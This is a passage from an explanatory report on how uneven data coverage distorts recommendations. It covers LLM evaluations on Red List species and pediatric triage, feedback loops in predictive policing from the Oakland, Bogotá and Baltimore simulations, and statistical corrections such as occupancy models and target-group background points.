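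Adding cost data also changed the ranking of sites. In a simulation with ten species, adding an eleventh left the ranking almost intact, with a correlation of at least 0.91 between the old and new ranks. Adding a first cost map produced correlations from 0.92 down to −0.81. The ranking nearly reversed when the sites richest in species were also the most expensive.

These formulas understate the effect of uneven coverage in two situations. The first is when many species share a gap, as when surveyors have neglected a whole region and the values in all its species maps may be too low. With a coverage of 0.3 for every species, B is 70% too low, which has the same effect as overstating the cost more than threefold. The second is when a plan sets a target for each species, because whether a site is indispensable can then depend on a single map. Kujala and colleagues deliberately left such interactions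 between sites out of their formulas. They also note that planning programs often subtract weighted costs from benefits instead of dividing benefits by costs, in which case the influence of costs depends on the weight.

A degradation test should therefore also alter the cost map, in proportion to how wrong it might be. Prices can change faster than habitats. Kujala and colleagues suggest running uncertain analyses with and without costs, which shows how much of the plan comes from each kind of data. If a plausible error in land prices changes the plan more than a plausible gap in beetle records, the planner should check the prices first.

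### Language models and little-known species

A language model that advises on conservation can have gaps in both the text it learned from and the evidence a user gives it. Most users can't remove some of a model's training data and retrain it, but they can compare its answers about well-documented and poorly documented species. This comparison is weaker evidence than a degradation test, because the species also differ in other ways.

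Uryu (2025) made this comparison for 21,955 species in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*. The Red List is the main international inventory of extinction risk. In August 2025, five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered multiple-choice questions about each species' taxonomy, then named its Red List category, the countries where it lives and the threats it faces.

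The gap between vertebrates and fungi was larger when the models named the countries where a species occurs than when they classified it. They classified 95.6% of vertebrates and 87.5% of fungi correctly, but scored 53.5% and 16.7% on naming countries. A planner who tested a model on classification would conclude that it was fairly accurate on fungi, and could then rely on it for range information that was mostly wrong.

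Better-known groups did not always score higher. Birds have by far the most records in GBIF but had the lowest classification score of any vertebrate group, at 93.9%. Amphibians scored higher than mammals on the countries where species occur, 59.2% against 51%, possibly because many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges. For Red List categories, mammals scored 50.8%, birds 36.4% and amphibians 33.5%.

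The models also had problems besides missing knowledge. On average, they named the right Red List category for 27.2% of species, less than the 32.2% they would have scored by always giving the most common category. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 42.8%. After accounting for the task and the model, the group a species belonged to explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The models answered without web search, and Uryu left out models specialized for reasoning, so these scores are a poor guide to the systems available in late 2026. A planner can easily repeat the comparison between groups on a new model, and should do so separately for each task the model will perform.

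A true degradation test would vary the evidence in the prompt. An analyst could give a model the full file on a well-studied mammal and ask how urgently the species needs protection, then cut the file to what is typically available for a fungus and ask again. The analyst would need to replace the mammal's name with an invented one and remove other identifying details. Otherwise, the model may fill the gaps from memory and look more robust to missing data than it is for species it has never read about.

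### Removing information from triage records

Many American emergency departments sort patients by urgency using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 353 records from a children's hospital. They then removed either the physical examination or the vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, and reran three of the setups.

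The table gives results for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the team had trained further on the hospital's records. Each figure is a share of all cases. "Serious under-triage" means the nurse gave the patient a 2 (high risk) and the model gave a 3, 4 or 5.

| Model | Record | Disagreed with the nurse | Rated too urgent | Serious under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
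| GPT-4o | Complete | 57.0% | 49.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | No physical examination | 51.0% | 37.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | No vital signs | 48.4% | 37.0% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Complete | 25.9% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | No physical examination | 29.0% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | No vital signs | 29.8% | 13.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4o's total disagreement fell when it had less information, because it overestimated the urgency of fewer children's cases. But serious under-triage rose about fourfold, from roughly 8 children in 353 to about 30 or 36. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that missing data did no harm. The test therefore has to count each kind of error separately and give the most weight to the most dangerous kind.

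The fine-tuned model changed much less, but it made more serious under-triage errors than GPT-4o when records were complete, so the choice between them depends on how often records are incomplete. The nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the nurse in 74.

Removing the same field from every record does not reproduce the gaps in real records. *CRS-Triage* (2026) notes that missing values can reflect how clinicians decide what to measure. A nurse might skip a full set of vital signs because a child looks well, or because the department is overwhelmed. An analyst could imitate this by finding which patients' records usually lack vital signs, then removing the vital signs from complete records of similar patients.

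Many evaluations avoid the problem by testing only complete records. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) included only patients with no missing triage fields, which left a pool of 180,057. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) sampled patients with different amounts of missing data. This is more realistic, but patients with incomplete records may also be harder to assess for other reasons. Isolating the effect of missing data therefore also requires removing information from the same patient's record.

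*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) proposes another approach, in which evaluators invent patients and decide which facts each one fails to mention. It argues that a safe system should look for the missing warning sign and keep treating the case as urgent in the meantime. A test that accepts only a number from 1 to 5 cannot show whether a model would have asked the right question. Evaluators know the correct answer for patients they invent, but the omissions are only as realistic as the evaluators make them.

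### Separating missing data from other effects on the model

A language model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the missing information. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one nonclinical detail at a time, such as the patient's language or insurance, to otherwise identical cases. Their precautions are also useful when removing information.

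They first ran the same 352 cases five times on each of the ten models. One model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so they excluded it because any later change in its answers could have been random.

Some ratings change simply because the text was edited. Adding a line that said the patient spoke English changed 6.3% of the fine-tuned triage model's ratings, and adding one that said the patient needed an interpreter changed 5.4%. An auditor who tested only the second line might have attributed the changes to the need for an interpreter, when almost any extra line could have caused them. In a degradation test, the matching control is to remove an irrelevant line of similar length.

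The team also checked whether the models responded when they should. When the team added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model moved every case to a more urgent level. This check matters because a model that ignores most of a record will easily pass a degradation test. If a model never used the vital signs, its answers will stay the same when those signs are missing, and may be wrong in both cases. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found a related fault by giving models a growing part of the conversation between nurse and patient. The models settled on the patient's main complaint and failed to make proper use of what came later.

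Each rerun should also start in a new conversation. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, which divided a medical resource between two patients, then answered again after learning one more fact about each, such as their sex or income. In half of the 32 comparisons, the new fact's effect changed significantly when the model could see its earlier answer, growing in 11 and shrinking in five. An analyst who removes data partway through a conversation therefore measures the combined effect of the earlier answer and the gap. If staff will use the system in long conversations, the analyst should test that setup separately.

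### How well-covered cases can mislead

A degradation test assumes that the well-covered case would behave like the poorly covered one if both had the same gaps. There are often reasons to doubt this. The proteas are the best-known family of vascular plants in their region, and blackbirds are easy to see and mostly easy to identify. The triage team chose its 353 children from about 117,600 visits because their records were complete. The test also left out mental health cases and most of the sickest children, who bypass ordinary triage. The team describes its results as a likely upper bound on performance with real notes.

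The true harm in the planners' region could be larger or smaller than in the test region. Surveys concentrated near roads most easily miss species with small ranges, so a region with more of these species would lose more than the test region, while one where most species are widespread would lose less. Planners can get some idea of how much the harm varies by repeating the test in several well-surveyed regions that differ in climate, terrain and the typical size of species' ranges. If the results vary widely, no single one is a safe estimate for the planners' own region.

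Thinning also cannot test the effect of leaving out species that nobody has recorded, because they are missing from the full data too. *Mapping All Species* (Sharma, Cohen and Jetz, 2026) describes models that use evolutionary relationships to include more of the species that analyses usually drop for lack of data. One of the paper's aims is to measure how much dropping these species biases conservation analyses. The method still depends on an assumption about how closely a little-known species resembles its relatives.

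A planner with no suitable well-covered case can thin the region's own records instead. If a random half of them produces a very different plan, the current plan probably depends too much on which records happen to exist. A similar plan is less informative. If all the records come from the same few roads, the half will have the same gaps as the full set, and both plans can miss the species that live elsewhere.

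## Checking whether decisions create the data: predictive policing

A degradation test cannot show how a plan will affect later records, so evaluators need a separate check for feedback loops, in which a system's decisions determine the data it learns from next. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of such loops for predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

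### Discovered and reported crime

Police records contain both crimes that the public reports, such as burglaries, and crimes that officers discover, such as drug possession. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyze the two separately in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Victims can call from anywhere, but officers can discover crimes only where they go, so a system that directs patrols also determines where officers can discover crimes.

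The team's main example was PredPol, the best-known program of this kind at the time. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area. The predicted rate in area r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σᵢ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of its earlier recorded crimes. A recorded crime raises the prediction by θω at once, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. In total it adds θ expected crimes. The formula makes no distinction between a crime that an officer found and one that a victim reported. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation of why the model suits earthquakes better than crime: there are seismographs everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens.

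### How the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues studied the loop with an urn model. A city has two areas and one officer. The urn holds a red ball for each past crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

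If the two areas have equal crime rates, the correct split is 50:50, but the urn has no tendency to move toward that split. If it starts with one ball of each color, each color's share settles at a random value, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. An area that gains a few balls by luck gets more patrols, which then find more crime there.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If A's share of the balls is x, then

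A's expected share of new balls = 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

When A's share, x, is 50%, A gets 47.6% of the new balls. When x has fallen to 40%, A gets only 37.7%. A's share of the new balls is below x whenever x is between 0 and 100%, so x keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, although A's correct share is 10/21, or 47.6%.

Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. If the urn starts with equal numbers and chance is ignored, A still gets about 35% of patrols after B's records have grown a thousandfold. With rates of 10% and 20%, A's share would be down to 3% by then. A system that discards old records, as PredPol did, concentrates them sooner because recent patrols account for more of its data.

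### Adding crimes that the public reports

Reports slow the loop because A's residents can add balls to the urn even when the officer is in B. Let w be the weight of discoveries in the data and 1 − w the weight of reports, and suppose that both reflect the true crime rates, a in area A and b in area B. A's share of patrols then settles at

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κa/(a + b)],

where κ = (1 − w)(a + b) / (w(b − a)).

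A large κ means that reports outweigh the difference in discoveries. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and x is 11 − √111, or about 0.46. If discoveries have nine tenths of the weight, κ falls to about 2.3 and x to 0.38. The table adds a case in which B has twice as much crime as A:

| Weight of discoveries | A's share of patrols (rates 10% and 11%) | A's share of patrols (rates 10% and 20%) |
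|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 48% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Reports stop the runaway feedback but do not remove the error. With equal weights and similar crime rates, the error is only about one percentage point, too small to matter to most police departments. It grows as the crime rates diverge, which is also when a department has most to gain from allocating patrols well. An analyst should therefore start by finding out what proportion of the records are discoveries rather than reports.

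### Counting likely discoveries less

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by giving less weight to crimes discovered in areas where a patrol was more likely to be sent. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days the system sends the officer to A on 900 days and to B on 100. The officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction deletes each record with a probability equal to the chance of a patrol being sent to that area. This leaves about 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, or about nine each.

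An analyst can instead keep every record and divide each area's count of crimes found by patrols by the probability that a patrol was there. A's 90 crimes become 90/0.9 = 100, and B's 10 become 10/0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. Reported crimes need no such adjustment, because reports arrive whether or not a patrol is there.

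The correction changes only the program's input data, so a police department could apply it without access to the code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the true shares. The corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the true shares.

The method depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that discoveries per visit reflect the true crime rate, but this assumption fails if officers search people more aggressively in one area than another. The team says its solution might not work when discoveries and reports are inaccurate measures of crime. The model also assumes that patrols do not prevent any crime.

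Every area also needs a known, nonzero chance of a patrol. PredPol did not provide this in the city that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*. On every shift, it flagged the 24 squares with the highest predicted risk in each district, so chance played no part in which squares it flagged. To use the correction, a department would have to choose some patrol areas at random. Even then, estimates for rarely visited places would be very unstable, because a single discovery in a square with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a patrol would count as 1,000 crimes.

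### The Oakland simulation

The urn model built on an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reprints, they applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug crime suited the simulation because a national health survey collects people's own reports of drug use, whether or not the police know about it. To estimate drug use in each part of the city, Lum and Isaac combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching Oakland's demographics.

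Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But the police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere, and most residents of those two areas were non-white and had low incomes. When Lum and Isaac ran the predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

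This disparity came from the existing records, since the simulated patrols had not yet affected the data. In another run, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. The 20% was an assumption, so the run shows the direction of the feedback loop's effect but not its size in a real city.

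### The vendors' reply

Developers objected that their products did not work this way. PredPol says it excludes drug offenses, traffic citations and arrests, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The company behind HunchLab, a competing product, wrote in Element 84's *Why We Sold HunchLab* that it based its forecasts on public reports of crime. Oakland did not use PredPol, so a law professor called the simulation "hypothetical," according to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*.

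PredPol has not always described its product this way. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes the company listing drug crime among the crimes it predicted. But the discovery-only urn is a poor model for a city like the one in Jabri's study, which gave the program no data on drug offenses. That city used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and calls about gunfire, and later added burglaries.

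Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data had included crime reports as well as arrests. She also argued that the type of record was not the main issue, because public reports can be uneven too. Victims report some types of crime much more often than others, and reporting rates may also differ by neighborhood.

Reports also depend partly on patrols. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that people whom officers had previously stopped or questioned were less likely to report later crimes, and a Milwaukee study in which residents of Black neighborhoods called the police far less after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Heavy policing could therefore reduce the number of crimes residents report in an area while increasing the number police discover there.

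### Bogotá: bias without discoveries

Akpinar and colleagues tested the vendors' argument with a simulation that used only victims' reports. They took crime and reporting rates from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

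The team generated six years of artificial crimes that matched these rates, then made a second dataset by removing the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained two models similar to PredPol's, one on each dataset. The team divided the map into 1 km squares, and on each of 189 test days, each model selected the 50 squares with the most predicted crime as hot spots for patrols. The team repeated the whole process 50 times.

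The model trained on all crimes placed about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reports moved them toward districts where victims reported more:

| District | Victims who reported | Hot spots, compared with the true number | Lowest crime level that made a cell a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 20% of the true number | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | Too few | 0.73 |
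| Kennedy | 28% | 126% (3.3 too many) | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | Too many | 0.32 |
| Antonio Nariño | 33% | 0.6 too many | – |

The last column gives the average number of true crimes per day in a simulation with a fortieth of the city's population. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

In the survey, for example, 18% of residents in Usaquén were victims of crime and 13% of victims reported it, so the police would hear from about 2.3 of every 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, which gives about 3.6 of every 100. Usaquén had more victims per resident than Kennedy but would look safer in police records.

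The simulated patrols did not affect later data, so the simulation contains no feedback loop. Its results come entirely from uneven coverage, and they show that removing discoveries from the data does not fix this problem. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the problem does not depend on PredPol's formula. However, the crimes were artificial, and the sizes of the shifts are specific to Bogotá's survey.

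### Why rescaling helps only in part

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for uneven reporting by dividing each cell's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. In the districts they highlighted, this brought the number of hot spots at least as close to the true number as before. But the model often chose the wrong cells within a district. In Engativá, rescaling moved the minimum crime level for a hot spot further from the correct level.

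Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have 20 crimes. With a reporting rate of 13%, the police would learn of 2.6 crimes per cell on average, but by chance they might learn of five in one and one in the other. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 38 and 8. As with regions A and B earlier, dividing by coverage also multiplies random errors, so the optimizer tends to pick cells where crime is overestimated.

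A separate reporting rate for each cell would correct differences within districts, but it would require a survey in hundreds of small areas, and the random error would remain. Surveys also usually record where victims live rather than where the crimes happened. A person who lives in Kennedy and loses a phone downtown would affect the wrong rate. (The next section discusses statistical models that estimate unreported crime.)

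### The Baltimore simulation

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) restored the feedback loop between policing decisions and crime data, using real crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes were densest. They tested one version of hot spots policing that used the past month of crimes and another that used about a year.

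The team simulated 300 days starting in January 2019 under eight settings. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes in the data (all types or only aggravated assault) and the share of crimes that the public reported (none or 40%). Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so k officers together had a 1 − 0.5ᵏ chance of detecting it. Detected and reported crimes then went into the data used to plan the next day's patrols.

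Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly distributed over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map detected the most crime in six settings. A police department relying on a short trial could therefore choose a program that would do worse later.

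PredPol's algorithm moved patrols toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but in most settings it moved them toward White neighborhoods when it used all crimes. A city therefore cannot assume that its own system will repeat the Oakland result.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and applied the same reporting rate everywhere, so their simulation could not reproduce the kind of distortion found in Bogotá. The simulated patrols did not deter crime. It is also hard to tell how much of the drift came from the feedback loop, because real crime patterns changed during the year and patrols affected the data in every setting. A matching run without feedback would have separated the two causes.

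### Field trials

Deterrence can reverse the loop. If patrols prevent crimes that victims would have reported, recorded crime in the patrolled area falls, and the system sends patrols elsewhere. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a balancing loop, in contrast to a reinforcing one.

Estimates of how much crime predictive policing prevents vary between trials. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistically significant reduction. Another trial, in Pittsburgh, reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so the patrols added very few arrest records.

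Jabri studied PredPol in an American jurisdiction with over a million people. In November 2019, the police began using predictions based on a longer list of crimes, but the program kept computing the old predictions in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers received with similar squares that the program flagged but officers never received. Serious property and violent crime was about 30% lower in the squares that officers received, a difference of around three crimes per 1,000 squares per shift. It was also lower when she included the surrounding squares, which suggests that the crime had not simply moved next door.

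Calls about gunfire, however, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, an increase about as large as their usual average. Perhaps officers heard shots themselves, or residents were readier to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents may also have risen, though the evidence is weaker. The program's input included gunfire calls, which created a reinforcing loop, as well as burglaries and robberies, which created a balancing one. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a department includes in the program's input.

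Jabri had no data on where patrols went, and a program can create either kind of loop, or prevent crime, only if officers follow its predictions. Reporters for The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) asked police departments about this, but few answered, and those that did either could not recall or said that the predictions had not led to arrests. The Markup (2023) also found that predictions sold to a New Jersey police department were right less than 1% of the time.

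PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, was closing in 2023. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Geolitica's customers were moving to SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab. The results above therefore describe older products, and a department needs to check which records its current software uses.

### Who is harmed by thin records

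The harm from thin records depends on what officers do on patrol. If a system sends fewer patrols to an area because it has few records, residents avoid some stops and arrests when patrols mainly search people for drugs, but lose protection when patrols mainly deter burglary. The concern in Oakland was too many patrols where records were dense, while in Usaquén it was too few where records were thin.

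The same patrol can have both effects. In Jabri's study, serious crime fell in the flagged squares. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime also fell, but arrests of Black people for these crimes did not fall proportionally, and the additional arrests in traffic incidents were disproportionately of Black people. A department would need to count both prevented crimes and arrests to see the benefit and the harm.

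Income and race are unreliable guides to which areas are under-recorded. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, has the city's lowest reporting rate. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and the offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. An analyst should measure reporting in each area before deciding which areas need more patrols.

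### The same loop in wildlife surveys and medical testing

In conservation, visits by surveyors play the role that patrols play in policing. A high-ranking area may become a reserve, which attracts surveyors and birdwatchers, whose records then help it rank high again. The African bird collections described earlier are consistent with such a loop but do not prove one. A stronger test would compare how the number of visits changed after an area became a priority with how it changed in similar areas that did not.

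The loop works differently if planners count species rather than sightings, because an area can run out of unrecorded species. This kind of loop is most dangerous when the system makes all-or-nothing choices. Suppose each survey has a 20% chance of finding any given species. After 20 surveys, an area with 100 species will have about 99 on record. After two surveys, an area with 120 species will have about 43. If planners divide future surveys in proportion to recorded species, the second area will get 30% of them and soon catch up. If they survey only the top-ranked area, the second area's count will stay at 43 indefinitely.

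The same problem can arise in health care, with tests in place of patrols. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 untested patients, 10% of whom have diabetes, and last year's records show 30 diagnoses at the first clinic and 20 at the second. If a hospital divides 500 tests in that proportion, it will test 300 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, and find about 30 and 20 cases. The records will then appear to confirm that the first clinic needs more tests. As in the urn with equal crime rates, nothing corrects the initial imbalance. Dividing diagnoses by tests reveals the imbalance, because 10% of tests are positive at both clinics, as long as both choose which patients to test in the same way.

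This loop weakens as the first clinic runs out of untested patients. It lasts longer if a model never selects certain patients. In the UK Biobank study described earlier, the model trained on recorded diagnoses missed most diabetes cases among undiagnosed non-white participants. If a hospital tested only the people such a model selected and then retrained it on the results, the people it missed would still count as healthy.

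A system can also change health data through its other effects on people. Google Flu Trends estimated flu outbreaks from internet searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame this on Google's own search suggestions, because the suggestions prompted people without flu to search for it.

### How to look for a loop

An analyst can first label each record with its source and ask whether it would exist if the system had recommended something else. A burglary report probably would, but a drug arrest made during a recommended patrol probably would not. Rerunning the optimizer without records like the drug arrest shows how much the recommendation depends on them. The remaining records may still be unrepresentative, as the Bogotá simulation showed.

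If patrols become more concentrated every month while a victimization survey shows that crime does not, a reinforcing loop is a likely cause. Rates such as crimes discovered per patrol hour, species found per visit and positive results per test are also more informative than totals, which rise with effort. To calculate these rates, an organization has to log where its staff actually went, including visits that found nothing.

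The most convincing test is to withhold some recommendations at random. A department could have its software flag 100 map squares, send officers to 80 of them chosen at random, and compare the records from the two groups. If the patrolled squares have more drug arrests and fewer burglary reports, the department knows which records patrols are changing and in which direction. Before deployment, developers can only simulate this. One existing tool runs such simulations under many assumptions and ranks the assumptions by their effect on long-term fairness, so developers know what to measure first once the system is in use.

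## Correcting estimates for uneven observation

An analyst who has found a gap that changes the recommendation can try to correct the estimates before the optimizer uses them. Corrections in conservation, health care and policing all start from the same equation:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of being recorded.

A recorded illness rate of 8% could mean that 10% of patients are ill and doctors diagnose 80% of them, or that 16% are ill and doctors diagnose half. Both produce the same records, and collecting more of them would only make the 8% estimate more precise. To separate the true illness rate from the diagnosis rate, an analyst needs something from outside those records, such as repeat visits, a systematic survey, or an assumption about what affects one rate and not the other.

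Arens and colleagues break the equation down further for plants. The number of map cells with a record of a species equals

cells in its range × share of those cells that anyone visited × share of visited cells where someone recorded it.

A plant has records in ten cells if its range covers 2,000 cells, people have visited 10% of them, and visitors have recorded the plant in 5% of the visited cells. A range map provides the size of the range, and records of other species show how much of it people have visited. The 5% recording rate may be low because the plant is scarce, because visitors find it dull and seldom record it, or both.

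### Thinning the records

Spatial thinning is the simplest correction. The analyst divides the map into cells and keeps at most one record of a species per cell, so a park with 5,000 sightings of an oak counts no more than a hillside with one. Some analysts also cap the number of cells per species, which stops the most common species from dominating a model trained on many species at once.

Thinning assumes that a cell has extra records because people visited it more often, not because it has more oaks. Where effort is fairly even, thinning discards real information about abundance. A more serious limit is that it cannot add records to cells that nobody has visited. If the thinned map still follows the road network, or if accuracy falls for well-surveyed species, thinning was either the wrong remedy or too weak.

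### Target-group background points

Species distribution models usually compare sightings with background points, a sample of places that represents the available conditions. If these points are random but the sightings come from roadsides, the model overestimates how suitable roadsides are for the species. Target-group background points come only from places where someone recorded a member of a related group, such as any beetle for a model of one beetle species, so they have much the same roadside bias as the sightings.

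In the ideal case, effort cancels out. Let e be the observation effort at a place, λ the density of the species and Λ the density of the whole group. Records of the species are proportional to eλ and records of the group to eΛ, so their ratio is λ/Λ. For effort to cancel, the background points must be drawn in proportion to the group's records. A common version gives every cell with at least one record the same chance of being drawn, which removes only part of the bias.

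The ratio also has a drawback, since it measures a species' abundance relative to its group. Suppose a beetle species has 10 individuals per hectare in both forest and heath, but the forest has 100 beetles of all kinds per hectare and the heath has 50. The species makes up 10% of forest beetles and 20% of heath beetles, so the model rates the heath twice as high.

Like a coverage map, the method needs a group of species that the same people find in the same way. El-Gabbas suggests that several thousand records are usually enough, and advises repeating the analysis with the species' family, order and class as the group. If the resulting maps differ a lot, they depend on the choice of group, and the analyst needs a reason to prefer one group, based on how people record species in the field.

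### Observation effort as a model input

The analyst can instead give the model a map of effort along with the climate and soil maps. A simple version is

log(expected records) = a + b × climate + c × log(effort).

After fitting the model, the analyst predicts every cell as if all had received the same effort. This assumes the data vary enough to separate the effects of climate and effort. If every cold cell is also rarely visited, the model can attribute the missing records to either the cold or the low effort. Two warning signs are a strong correlation between the effort map and the climate maps, and predictions that change sharply when the analyst adds or drops one input.

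In the formula above, the chosen level of effort multiplies every prediction by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking of cells. It can change the ranking in models that allow effort and climate to interact, such as decision trees. El-Gabbas recommends a typical level, such as the median or 75th percentile of effort in the region used to fit the model. Using the maximum is risky because few places receive that much effort, so the model is fitted with few data from such conditions.

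### Repeat visits

Occupancy models use repeat visits to estimate the chance of detection directly. Suppose surveyors visit 100 ponds twice, looking for a newt. They find it on both visits at 18 ponds, on one visit at 24 and on neither at 58. Let ψ be the share of ponds with newts and p the chance of finding them on one visit to such a pond. The expected shares are

both visits: ψp²; one visit: 2ψp(1 − p); neither: 1 − ψ + ψ(1 − p)².

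Dividing the first by the second gives p/(2(1 − p)) = 18/24, so p is 0.6. Then ψ = 0.18/0.36 = 0.5. Surveyors saw newts at 42 ponds, and the model estimates that 50 have them.

The calculation assumes that newts do not come or go between visits, that the visits are independent, that nobody mistakes another animal for a newt, and that newts are equally easy to find at every occupied pond. The last assumption often fails. Suppose 50 ponds have newts, but surveyors find them 90% of the time at half of those ponds and 10% of the time at the other half. On average, they will find newts on both visits at 20.5 ponds and on only one visit at 9. The model then estimates p at 0.82 and ψ at 0.30, barely above the 29.5% of ponds with a sighting. Misidentification makes the estimate too high instead. In the original example, a 5% chance per visit of a false sighting at empty ponds would raise the estimate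 from 50% to about 58%.

Analysts cannot detect either fault from two visits per pond, because two unknowns can fit the two shares perfectly. With five visits, uneven detection produces more ponds with one or five sightings, and fewer with two or three, than expected. The analyst can then model detection using recorded conditions that affect it, such as murky water. Most casual records cannot be used this way because nobody logged the visits that found nothing.

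### Joining casual records to surveys

In a systematic survey, observers search every site equally hard, but surveys are expensive and cover few sites. Casual records cover more sites, but the search effort behind them is unknown. Joint models assume that both sources reflect the same underlying distribution and use the survey to estimate the bias in the casual records.

For example, surveyors search equal areas near roads and far from them, and find 60 plants of a common shrub near roads and 90 far away. Casual records from two zones of equal size include 3,000 of the shrub near roads and 450 far away. The shrub is 1.5 times as common in the remote zone but has only 0.15 times as many casual records there, so a plant near a road is ten times as likely to be recorded. The analyst can apply this ratio to a rare herb that the surveyors rarely found. If the herb has 40 casual records near roads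 and 8 far away, multiplying the remote count by ten gives 80, so the herb is probably twice as common in the remote zone.

The second step fails if people treat the herb differently from other plants. Botanists may hike a long way to see a famous rarity, so its remote records need less correction than this step applies, and the estimate comes out too high. Casual records also greatly outnumber survey records, so they can outweigh the better data if the model describes their bias wrongly. To check for this, the analyst can hold back some survey sites and compare how well they are predicted by the joint model and by a model built from the remaining survey sites alone. If the joint model does worse, the casual records are reducing accuracy.

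### The SAGE benchmark

Testing a correction properly requires data that do not share the bias. SAGE, which Arens and colleagues released in 2026, trains models on 89.8 million GBIF records of plants and tests them on 53,336 map cells with complete plant lists. Each place has 52 measurements of climate, soil, terrain and human activity. The team tuned the models on a fifth of the test cells and scored them on the rest.

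The score is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher value to a randomly chosen place with the species than to one without it. Guessing scores 50%. The team divided species at the median by how much of their range people had visited and by how often people recorded them there. The table follows one neural network as the team added changes one by one, with random forests for comparison:

| Model | All species | Little-visited range, rarely recorded | Little-visited range, often recorded | Well-visited range, rarely recorded | Well-visited range, often recorded |
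|---|---|---|---|---|---|
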